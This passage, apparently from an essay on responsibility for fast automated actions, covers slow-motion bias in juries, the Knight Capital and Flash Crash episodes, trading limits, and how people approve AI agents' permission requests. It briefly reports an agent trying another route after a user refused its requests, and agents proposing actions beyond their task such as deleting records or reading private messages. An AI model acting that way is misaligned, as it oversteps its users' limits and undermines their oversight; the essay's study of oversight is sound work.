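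An agent's acts can also reflect the carelessness of the person using it. If the hardware owner knew that purchasing agents sometimes repeat mistakes and could not be bothered to set a spending cap, the orders would reflect how little she cared about her supplier.

The reply is strongest where the machine adds something that nobody intended. Suppose the landlord asks only for reliable tenants, and the agent rejects people with foreign-sounding names because of a pattern in its training data. The rejections express neither his prejudice nor his considered choice. The agent sent the rejection emails too quickly for him to review the list. If he had seen it first, he could have objected or let it stand, which would have made the rejections his choice.

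The argument shows that speed can remove one of the ways a machine's act becomes a person's own, which matters most when the act does not already express what the person wants. It does not show that nobody is responsible for what fast machines do. The landlord may still be to blame for an earlier choice, such as using the agent without checking how it selects people.

### Time to reflect in criminal law

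The deliberation argument treats reflection as a condition of any blame, whereas criminal law has often used it to decide how serious a crime is. In WTTW's *Actions Seen as More Intentional in Slow Motion, Study Finds*, Rob Owen, a Northwestern University law professor who has defended people facing the death penalty, says that the degree of homicide has traditionally depended partly on whether the killer thought about the act in advance or formed the intent while acting.

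John Lewis shot and killed a Philadelphia police officer during an armed robbery, and went on trial in 2009. The prosecution convinced the jurors that the shooting was premeditated, which made it first-degree murder with a possible death sentence. A reflexive shooting would still have been murder, but in the second degree, with life in prison. The case is an imperfect counterexample to the argument that responsibility requires deliberation, since Lewis had presumably thought about committing the robbery.

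American courts have taken different views of how much time premeditation needs. In Commonwealth v. Drum (1868), a Pennsylvania court held that almost no interval is too short. A century later, in People v. Anderson, the Supreme Court of California looked for evidence that the killer had really reflected. If an instant is enough, it is hard to say how a premeditated killing differs from any other intentional one. Requiring evidence of reflection is also difficult, because a killer who planned everything in his head may leave little for the jury to examine.

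Looking for real reflection makes more sense when a machine does the harm, because the person's thinking matters more than how long the act took. Someone who spends a week preparing software to attack a hospital has premeditated the attack, even if the software carries it out in a millisecond. A program that compares a thousand options in that millisecond gives its owner no time to reflect.

### Slow motion and perceived intent

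Lewis's jurors saw surveillance video of the shooting in slow motion, which may have affected how much time he seemed to have. In *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, Converse, Caruso and Burns (2016) report four experiments in which 1,610 people watched real footage of a murder or replays of violent contact in professional football. They found that slow motion could make the same action seem more intentional.

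Chicago Booth's *CBR Briefing #64* compares people who watched a shooting at regular speed with people who watched it in slow motion. Viewers rated how much time the gunman had to assess the situation before he fired, from 0 for almost none to 100 for quite a lot. The rating was 55 at regular speed and 69 in slow motion. The researchers also simulated 1,000 juries for each version. At regular speed, 39 juries unanimously agreed that he had shot with intent to kill, compared with 150 in slow motion.

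A fairly small shift in individual opinion can produce a difference of that size. If twelve jurors voted independently, and each had a 76% chance of seeing an intent to kill, about 39 juries in 1,000 would be unanimous. At 85%, about 150 would be. Real jurors talk to each other, so these figures are only a guide.

Knowing how much time passed does not fully correct the impression that slow motion creates. According to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, people who watched in slow motion still felt that the gunman had more time. The prosecution in the Lewis case argued that jurors could not be biased because they had seen the video at both regular speed and in slow motion. MindBlog's *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (2016) describes four more experiments, with 2,737 people, in which seeing both versions reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

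This bias cannot be justified. Slow motion may help a jury work out when someone reached for a gun, but jurors who conclude from it that the gunman had longer to think are mistaken, because playback speed does not change how long he had.

Other experiments make the size of the problem less certain. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, slow-motion clips increased the odds that referees would choose a harsher penalty, with a clear effect for high-impact tackles. But *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* found that playback speed had no significant effect on elite officials' judgments of intent. Their training may have protected them. Another possibility is that slow motion makes a tackle look worse but not more deliberate.

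Psychologists in Italy tried much smaller changes in speed. They showed 300 people a 45-second surveillance video in which a man punches another passenger off a bus, and the victim hits his head on the edge of the pavement. The video ran at one of five speeds, from 12% slower than normal to 12% faster. People rated the attacker from 0 to 10 for hitting, harming and killing the victim. Speed had no significant overall effect on ratings of responsibility, predictability or criminal intent. But people who saw the slowest version held the attacker more responsible for killing the victim than those who saw the fastest did.

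The wording of the question mattered more. Responsibility ratings averaged 8.5 for hitting, 8.4 for harming and 7.3 for killing, although the researchers had expected killing to score highest. Predictability ratings fell from 5.3 for hitting to 2.2 for killing. This seems reasonable, because a man who punches someone obviously means to hit him but may not expect to kill him. People may likewise hold the hardware owner more responsible for "a wrong order" than for "4,800 wrong orders in one night".

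Investigators also review a fast machine's actions much more slowly than they happened. They may spend days reading a log of what a trading program did in one second. These experiments did not test logs, but reading one slowly, line by line, could easily make it seem that the person on duty had time to step in. Printing the exact time beside each line might not remove that impression.

### Quick decisions and moral character

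People can also blame someone more because he decided quickly. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, asked 119 people to read about two men, Justin and Nate, who each found a wallet full of cash. Justin decided quickly, and Nate only after long deliberation. Participants thought Justin had a worse character than Nate when both men kept the money, and a better one when both handed in the wallet.

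Speed seems to affect judgments of character because a quick choice looks certain. On a seven-point scale, people rated Justin's certainty at 6.2 and Nate's at 2.3, and this difference statistically accounted for the effect.

A second experiment had 553 students read about Pamela, a struggling mother whose wealthy employer offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt her son. She suspects his interest in the boy is not innocent. Students judged her more harshly if she accepted after three seconds than if she accepted after three days. If she refused, they judged her slightly better for refusing quickly, though that difference could have been due to chance. They also took a quick acceptance as a sign that she cared more about the money than about protecting her child.

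In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people condemned a hospital director more if he deliberated for a long time over whether to pay for a sick child's operation, whatever he decided. Critcher and colleagues repeated the experiment with 181 students, using only the version in which he lets the child die, and got the opposite result. On a nine-point scale of how harshly to treat him, the average was 4.2 if he decided quickly and 3.4 if he decided slowly.

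Taking more time to act can be evidence of intention, but also of mixed feelings. Viewers of the shooting were unsure what the gunman intended, and they blamed him more when he appeared to have had longer because the extra time made the intention seem more likely. Nobody doubted that Justin meant to keep the money. People blamed him more when he decided quickly because they inferred from his speed how little the decision troubled him.

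Justin and Pamela could have taken longer to decide, so these results do not refute the claim that responsibility requires at least a chance to deliberate. Critcher and colleagues leave open how people judge someone who has to decide quickly. Critcher and Inbar (2013), in *When Does a Defendant's Impulsivity Exculpate vs. Incriminate?*, distinguish people who act rashly because they are upset from people who just decide very fast. Critcher and Inbar expect a fast decision to increase blame when emotion did not cause it.

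Judging character by speed can be reasonable, because someone who hesitates over a stolen wallet probably feels some pull towards returning it. But speed is weak evidence of character. Critcher and colleagues point out that a person may also decide quickly because she has not understood the choice, or slowly because its moral implications are unclear to her.

Speed is even weaker evidence of character when a machine decides. An AI system that rejects a loan application in ten milliseconds probably approves others just as quickly, so its speed is no sign that the decision was easy, let alone that the bank's managers were indifferent to the applicant. The same applies to a supervisor who has three seconds to respond because someone designed the system that way. Blaming her as people blame Justin would be a mistake, because she did not choose to decide so quickly.

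### Do people want AI to take its time?

Adelle Yang, a marketing researcher at the National University of Singapore, tested whether people always prefer faster AI. *Reverence over Rapidness* reports twelve experiments with 6,971 people, all with plans registered in advance. People thought more highly of an AI system that took longer over moral trade-offs than over non-moral trade-offs with the same structure. The moral problems included the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and more ordinary questions about dividing resources. The preference disappeared when the decision was not moral or did not involve a trade-off.

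This fits better than it may seem with people's admiration for Justin when he quickly returned the wallet, because his choice had an obvious right answer. Critcher and colleagues explicitly leave aside true dilemmas, where the right option is unclear, and people may well expect a good person to struggle with those.

An AI system's delay is poor evidence that it struggled with a decision. But people preferred slower moral decisions even when the delay led to worse outcomes. Yang attributes this preference mainly to people's intuitions about good moral decision-makers, which they extend too far, rather than to specific beliefs about the AI system's mind or the quality of its decisions.

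A developer could win approval by making a system pause for three seconds before it answers a moral question, even if the system does nothing in that time. The pause might reassure people, but it would not improve the decision or make anyone more responsible for it.

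## Control as the power to stop a system in time

A pause gives people more control over a machine only if somebody can use it to step in. A supervisor mostly controls a machine by being able to interrupt it, which is worth little if the harm comes first. She controls an outcome in this way only if her stop time is shorter than the time the machine takes to do serious harm. Stop time is the time people need to detect a fault, decide to halt the system and make the halt take effect. If the machine works at a steady rate, then

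acts completed before the halt = rate of action × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect)

Suppose the owner of the hardware shops is awake when her agent starts ordering pallets. The email reaches her after five minutes, she takes three to read it and decide, and she takes one more to switch the agent off. The agent places 20 orders a minute, so it places 20 × (5 + 3 + 1) = 180 orders before it stops.

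A faster agent would trigger the alarm email sooner, but the person receiving it would still need four minutes to respond. A better alarm therefore does little to control a very fast machine if a person still has to respond.

Rearranging the formula gives the fastest pace she can supervise. If she could tolerate 120 wrong orders and 100 came before the email, 20 more could come during her four minutes, so the agent could safely place one order every 12 seconds.

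Defining control as the power to stop a system in time fits supervisors, but there are other kinds of control. Someone who throws a stone cannot stop it in the air, but she controls roughly where it lands by aiming.

### When counting acts is misleading

The formula counts acts, which can be a poor measure of harm. If the supplier has only 500 pallets, the agent does most of its damage in the first 25 minutes, and stopping it after three hours is hardly better than stopping it after four.

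Harm can also happen all at once. An agent may need only one command to delete the shops' customer records, so by the time anyone detects the fault there is nothing left to stop. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. The owner can cancel most of the pallets before the warehouse opens, but she could not take back an email that sent her customers' addresses to a stranger, and one such email may be worse than 180 wrong orders.

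The rate may also change while people are trying to reduce it to zero. At the brokerage Knight Capital, an attempted repair made the fault worse.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012, Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. On 1 August its software made billions of dollars' worth of trades that nobody intended. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, described what went wrong in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

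The fault was in a router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

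In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the code, and nobody checked. When orders with that setting arrived on the morning of 1 August, that server ran Power Peg, which kept trading because it no longer had a counter to stop it.

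In about 45 minutes, Knight's trading system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in others. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

That is an average of about 89,000 trades and $10.2 million a minute. The table shows what an earlier stop might have saved, with one column for a loss that grows in proportion to the number of trades and another for a loss that grows with the square of that number. The loss could grow faster than the number of trades because a large unwanted position can be harder to sell at a good price than a small one.

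| Time until the router stops | Trades | Loss, if proportional | Loss, if it grows with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 4 million | $460 million | $460 million |
| 20 minutes | 1.8 million | $204 million | $91 million |
| 5 minutes | 444,000 | $51 million | $6 million |
| 1 minute | 89,000 | $10 million | $0.2 million |

A five-minute stop would have saved about $409 million on the first assumption and $454 million on the second. These figures are rough because the trades may not have come at a steady rate and the final loss depended on later prices.

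Knight had a chance to detect the fault before it did any damage. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alarms, did not show the limits for each account, and fell behind when trading was heavy. They could see that something was odd but could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

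Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

People can stop a machine without knowing what is wrong with it. In hindsight, Knight should have disconnected the router first and looked for the cause afterwards. But disconnecting it would have interrupted a large business, and nobody had told the technicians when to do it. It seems harsh to blame them much for hesitating.

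### What Knight was penalised for

The SEC censured the firm, fined it $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant. The order did not penalise any individual. According to the SEC's press release (2013), this was the agency's first case under the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers with direct market access to have controls that limit the risks.

The SEC found that Knight had been breaking this rule since at least 14 July 2011, more than a year before the accident, mainly by failing to set up the required safeguards. The router had no adequate check to compare outgoing orders with incoming ones. Such a check would have shown that the router was sending out millions of orders when only 212 had come in.

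The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. If the position had grown evenly and almost entirely in that account, it would have passed $2 million in less than a second. At that rate, even an enforced limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds.

The most useful precautions would have taken little effort. The SEC pointed out that having someone double-check the installation could have prevented the whole episode. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not ask whether it could stop wrong orders from other systems.

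Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice works well for Knight. When it decided how to install and monitor its software, it had control, time to think, and good reason to expect that the software would sometimes go wrong. It had much less excuse than the woman whose brain-computer interface was her only way to communicate.

The fine was small compared with the trading loss. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. Knight's trades also helped move the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%, so some investors lost money by trading at worse prices, while others got better ones.

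### The Flash Crash

Knight's accident began inside one firm, which could have stopped it. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, many firms' programs drove American share prices down and back up within about 36 minutes. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reported their investigation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that report at length and adds an analysis of more than 15,000 trading accounts.

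The trouble started with the E-mini, a futures contract that lets people bet on, or insure against, changes in the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. It used a program that aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how little time the sale took.

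Tying the program's selling speed to trading volume was less cautious than it may sound, because a market can be busy without having many people who want to buy and hold. Fast traders kept buying contracts and selling them on, which raised the volume and so made the program sell faster. An earlier version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues found that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day, so a program selling 9% of volume would also sell nearly eight times as fast.

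In principle, such a program could speed itself up without any new sellers. If each contract it sold changed hands more than about eleven times within the next minute, 9% of the resulting volume would be more than it had just sold. Even if this never happened, a few resales would still make the program sell faster than it otherwise would.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that investors who were mainly selling sold about 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, while those mainly buying bought about 50,000. Other traders had to take the remaining 30,000. The fastest traders, with 16 accounts, never held more than about 4,000 between them. Many of the other buyers sold matching shares or funds at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.

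Just before 2:45:28, the fastest traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. By then, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of what had been available that morning. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes.

The exchange's software then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It was designed to do this automatically if a chain of triggered orders would otherwise move the price by more than six index points. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. Trading restarted with an auction, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

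Five seconds is too short for a person to work out why a market is collapsing. The pause probably helped because it let buy orders build up before anyone could sell again. The timing suggests that the pause caused the recovery, but one recovery cannot prove it.

The pause did not stop the fund's program, which kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW. It also did not cover other markets. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Many of these came from ordinary investors' orders, including standing instructions to sell if a price fell.

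### Why nobody's intention explains the crash

The fund wanted to protect itself against a fall in prices, the fast traders wanted to make money without holding many contracts, and the ordinary investors with standing orders wanted to limit their losses. None of these goals required a crash. The crash came from how their orders interacted when traders were already nervous and buyers were scarce.

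Kirilenko and colleagues found little evidence that the fastest traders changed how they responded to prices while the market was falling. On the three days before the fall, these traders had tended to trade just before the price moved. They usually accounted for 34% of the buying that accepted a seller's price, but 58% of it immediately before a price rise. Their selling showed a similar pattern before a price drop.

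In the earlier version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. In a calm market, selling the last few contracts at a given price only makes a small price change happen slightly sooner. When many people are selling and few are buying, the same practice can make a fall worse.

The fund had 13 minutes to switch off its program before the pause, which should have been enough time for a person to act. But people who are selling to protect themselves against a fall have little reason to stop when prices fall. Daly says in *The Telltale Trade* that the mistake could have happened to anyone, but questions whether it was wise to sell so much so quickly with a "fire-and-forget algorithm". The fund could have set the program in advance not to sell below a certain price.

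The trader Navinder Sarao, who is sometimes called the man who caused the Flash Crash, was convicted of wire fraud and spoofing, not of causing the crash. American prosecutors initially charged him with 22 counts, but Fortune's *'Flash Crash' Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reports that he pleaded guilty to one count of each. Spoofing is placing orders that one intends to cancel before anyone trades on them, which can mislead others about supply or demand.

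According to Fortune, Sarao was charged with contributing to the crash, which is a weaker claim than causing it. In a separate civil case, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted contributing to an extreme order imbalance and creating artificial prices on several days, including 6 May 2010. The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million.

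Hedgeweek reports that the trader in that case admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on the day of the crash, but that the spoof orders he admitted placing dated from July 2011 onwards. In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, on top of the four months he had already spent in jail. Even then, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the fall.

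Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". That still seems right, though he wrote it long before Sarao's arrest. If Sarao meant to push the price down that afternoon, his intention explains only his own orders, not why the fund's program ignored the price or why so few people were willing to buy.

### Stopping a market without waiting for a person

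Financial regulators and exchanges have responded to these problems by requiring checks before a trade, tools that stop a firm's orders quickly, and automatic halts for whole markets. Telling people to watch their screens more carefully would not solve the problems.

The Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls designed to block certain orders before they reach the market. These are orders that are duplicated, have an unreasonable price or size, or would take the firm past a preset financial limit. Software can detect and reject such an order much faster than a person could. People deliberate earlier, when they set the limit. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

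European Union rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which lets them cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. This makes a stop take effect faster, but if a person has to trigger it, she still needs time to notice the fault and decide whether to use it.

A circuit breaker stops trading for everyone when prices move too far. The E-mini's five-second pause worked similarly. American stock exchanges also have a market-wide circuit breaker, which normally stops trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. Fifteen minutes is long enough for people to find out what has happened and reconsider their orders.

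| Safeguard | What people decide in advance | What stops the trading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Which orders and positions are too risky | Software blocks an order | Harmful orders may fall within the limit |
| Kill function | Who may use it, and when | Usually a person cancels the firm's orders | It cannot undo completed trades |
| Circuit breaker | How far prices may move | The exchange halts trading | Trouble can continue in other markets |

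A limit helps only if it measures the right thing. Knight had a rule that blocked orders priced more than 9.5% away from the best price on the market. The rule did not apply to the 212 orders, because Knight had received them before the market opened. Even if the rule had applied, it would have let through any number of unwanted orders at ordinary prices.

The safest place for a check is the last point before an action affects anyone else, because there it can catch mistakes from every earlier stage. Knight had several controls on orders before they reached the router, but the router itself created the errors.

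Choosing the limit means deciding how much harm to risk for the sake of convenience. A limit that is too low interrupts useful work and tempts people to switch it off. A broker as large as Knight, for example, could hardly do business if its software stopped whenever the whole firm held $2 million of shares. Raising the limit reduces these interruptions, but setting it too high lets a faulty machine do a great deal of damage.

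### Control through limits set in advance

The owner of the hardware shops also had a spending limit, but it only sent her an email. If the same limit had stopped the agent, she would have woken to about 100 wrong orders instead of 4,800. It would have given her that much control even while she slept, however fast the agent worked.

People can also set a limit without predicting the specific failure it will guard against. People at Knight needed only to know that software sometimes fails and to decide how much they were willing to lose when it did. They didn't need to predict that an old function would run again on the eighth server, just as the owner didn't need to foresee that a supplier would change its catalogue.

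This makes the epistemic condition for responsibility easier to meet. If a cap on orders works whatever the cause of the fault, not knowing the cause is a poor excuse for leaving out the cap. The owner may be blameless for the first wrong order, which she could hardly have prevented, but partly to blame for the 4,000th, which a simple cap would have stopped.

This could make it too easy to blame people, because after any accident someone can think of a limit that would have prevented it. A fairer test is whether the precaution was affordable and whether a careful person in that position would have thought of it. Knight does badly on this test because it already had software that shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they passed their limits. An individual shop owner may do better, especially if her agent's developer didn't offer a cap or made it hard to find.

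Limiting how many times an agent may act is not enough when a single act would do too much harm. A cap of three deletions a day, for example, would not protect the owner's customer records if one deletion could erase them. She could instead deny the agent access to the records, require a person to approve certain actions first, or not use the agent for that work. She can also make these choices in advance, so she does not have to be faster than the machine.

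Outside authorities may be even less able to intervene once a system is running. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that occasional checks do not give regulators suitable tools to oversee AI agents and intervene when necessary.

The person on duty often did not choose the system's limits. Suppose a firm asks a junior employee to watch a trading program on a screen that has no alarms and often lags, and never tells her when she may disconnect the program. If something goes wrong, she should explain what she saw. But the managers who chose the screen and the program's limits and speed had most of the control, and they had months to use it.

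## When a human approval counts as a decision

The owner of the hardware shops could also tell her agent to ask before every order. It places about 200 on a normal day, and giving each a minute's thought would take her three hours and twenty minutes. She would probably soon start clicking "approve" without reading. If a supplier then changed its catalogue, the pallets of screws would go through with her permission.

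Approving an act means giving the permission that lets it go ahead. The approval is also a decision only if the person understands what the act is and settles on doing it. A pharmacist who sees that a prescription is for ten times the normal dose has made a decision when she refuses it, even if she does so within a second. But someone who would approve a request whatever it contained hasn't decided on the act, however long she looks at the screen.

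### What a real decision requires

We can't tell from a click whether the person considered the request, but we can more easily find out whether she had a fair chance to. A fair chance seems to require five things.

| Condition | How the owner might lack it |
|---|---|
| Enough time | Requests arrive faster than she can read them |
| Relevant information | She sees a product code but not the quantity |
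| Competence | She does not know how many screws a shop can sell |
| Authority to refuse | Only her business partner may cancel an order |
| A realistic chance of refusing | After 100 routine requests, hardly anyone would notice a bad one |

If all five hold, other people can fairly treat her approval as a decision. If she was daydreaming when she clicked, the failure was her own. If one of the five is missing, her approval may show little more than that she was present.

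The last condition, the right to refuse, is the hardest to judge. That right is worth little if refusing costs the approver a bonus, or if the agent gets around the refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how people who work with software handle permission requests, describes a user who refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and could no longer tell whether it respected the limit they had tried to set.

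To test whether reviewers have a realistic chance of catching a bad request, an organization can slip an obviously bad one in among the ordinary ones and count how many reviewers refuse it. If only one reviewer in twenty misses it, that reviewer was probably careless, but if nineteen miss it, the problem is more likely the job itself. This fits the earlier suggestion that people are responsible for failing at things they can reliably do.

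These conditions still allow people to approve things they have not checked. A hospital director signs a budget with thousands of lines and relies on the accountants who prepared it. She can still make a real decision, but she is deciding to trust the accountants, so she needs to know how reliable they are. The owner could approve all 200 orders in the same way, but she could not then claim that a person checks each order.

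### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created 349 orders worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes three points at which the trader could have caught the mistake before any order left the firm.

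The trader first checked a field that normally showed the total value of the order. A price feed was down, so the software multiplied 58 million by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. This was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value, but the trader did not look at them.

A pop-up showed the trader 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Reading them all at one per second would have taken almost twelve minutes. The warning about the total value did not give the figure, because the software lacked the market data to calculate it. The trader could cancel everything or override all the warnings that traders were allowed to override, and chose the second option. Limits that no trader could override removed $248 billion of the orders.

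A final pop-up showed what remained, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended sale. The trader clicked "OK".

Other automatic controls then suspended most of the orders, but the software still sold $1.4 billion of shares. The trader noticed a problem about ten minutes after the selling began and took another three and a half minutes to cancel the remaining orders. One European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

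Despite the machine's speed, the trader had time to decide, because each screen waited for a click. The trader could also have cancelled the whole order and presumably knew that $196 billion was absurd, but lacked good information at the first two points. The last screen showed the right total, so it gave the trader the best chance to decide, though someone who has just seen the expected number and dismissed a long list of warnings may well treat another pop-up as a formality.

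The trader clearly never decided to sell $196 billion of shares. They seem somewhat to blame for the last click, but it is harder to fault them much for not reading 711 warnings.

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) added £33.9 million. Together the fines exceeded the trading loss, unlike the small fine in the Knight case.

Both regulators focused on the controls the firm had failed to build. Citigroup's New York desk had limited the total value of such orders since 2013, and traders could not override the limit. A limit like this would have cancelled the entire order, but the London desk had none. The Prudential Regulation Authority called the trader's error the immediate cause, but found that people could easily click through the warnings and said it had repeatedly told the firm its trading controls were poor.

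The people monitoring for such errors did no better than the trader. One team was covering for absent colleagues and did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's software had filtered out most of the relevant alerts. That team did not email a warning until about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and it followed up four hours later.

### How often people approve what an AI agent asks

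Claude Code has often asked users for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

A 97% approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. If 3% of requests are bad, a careful user who refuses exactly those has the same approval rate as one who refuses 3% at random.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. A rate that low suggests that the fault lies mostly in the job rather than in the testers.

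Anthropic used these results to argue for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake would not damage anything they cared about. People protecting their own files may be more careful, but probably not enough to eliminate the problem.

Users seem to pay more attention when the question is easier to understand. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many of these rejections may be requests for changes, but even those require some thought about the plan.

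Many permission requests give people little information on which to base a decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most requests show only the raw command on a single line. A request to run a program called "setup.py", for example, looks routine and doesn't show what the program will do.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the user saw a request that did not explain what the command would do to the files. Some cases involved both.

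People who do not write software also often approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action approved 40.3% of the requests for those seven. They spent about eight seconds on each request on average.

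Going beyond the task is not always harmful, and 30 of the 34 approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the share falls to 32%. But about a third also let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and the same number let it read private messages.

Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control under all three permission systems, including one in which they blocked much less. Feeling in control is therefore poor evidence that a person's approvals are decisions.

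### When people trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Many rules, including Article 14 of the EU AI Act, depend on human oversight, so this bias could weaken a lot of safeguards at once.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Effort matters for approvals because agreeing usually takes one click, while disagreeing may require an explanation or a search for something better.

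*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The bias was weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work.

Military training may also help. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. People had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%.

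The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% right in practice, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer her own answer to the machine's, so the difference between the groups may show that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft, not that they were wiser about AI. The cadets did, sensibly, change their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while this made almost no difference to the public.

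Kahn and colleagues asked people for their own answer before showing them any advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this as a safeguard, along with workloads that leave time to think and a written reason for agreeing as well as disagreeing. It also suggests auditing a sample of approvals. These measures would be impractical for 200 hardware orders a day, but quite practical for the few that are large or hard to cancel. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests could show whether an action can be undone, and require extra confirmation if it can't.

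### Approving an attack

Soldiers have good reasons to want faster decisions. If a missile is coming, a crew that takes an extra minute to think may lose the people it is defending. Speed can also save labour. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used a targeting system called Maven to target accurately 100 times faster. Twenty people using it performed about as well as a unit in the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff.

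Speeding up the search for targets does not require speeding up the final check. Suppose that finding a target takes ten hours and checking it takes 30 minutes. If software makes the search a hundred times as fast, the whole process takes 36 minutes, including the full check. Cutting the check to 20 seconds would save almost another half-hour. That half-hour could matter a great deal if the target is a rocket launcher about to fire, but it rarely matters if the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years.

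People who must decide very quickly can trust a machine too much or too little. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing the three men aboard, after the system mistook the aircraft for missiles. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. Telling crews to be more sceptical of their machines might have helped in 2003 but would have been bad advice in 1988.

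US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgment when she chooses where and when to switch on a missile defence system. That can be a real decision if she knows what the system will fire at and how often it makes mistakes. It may also be a better decision than an operator could make with a missile seconds away.

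### Twenty seconds for each target

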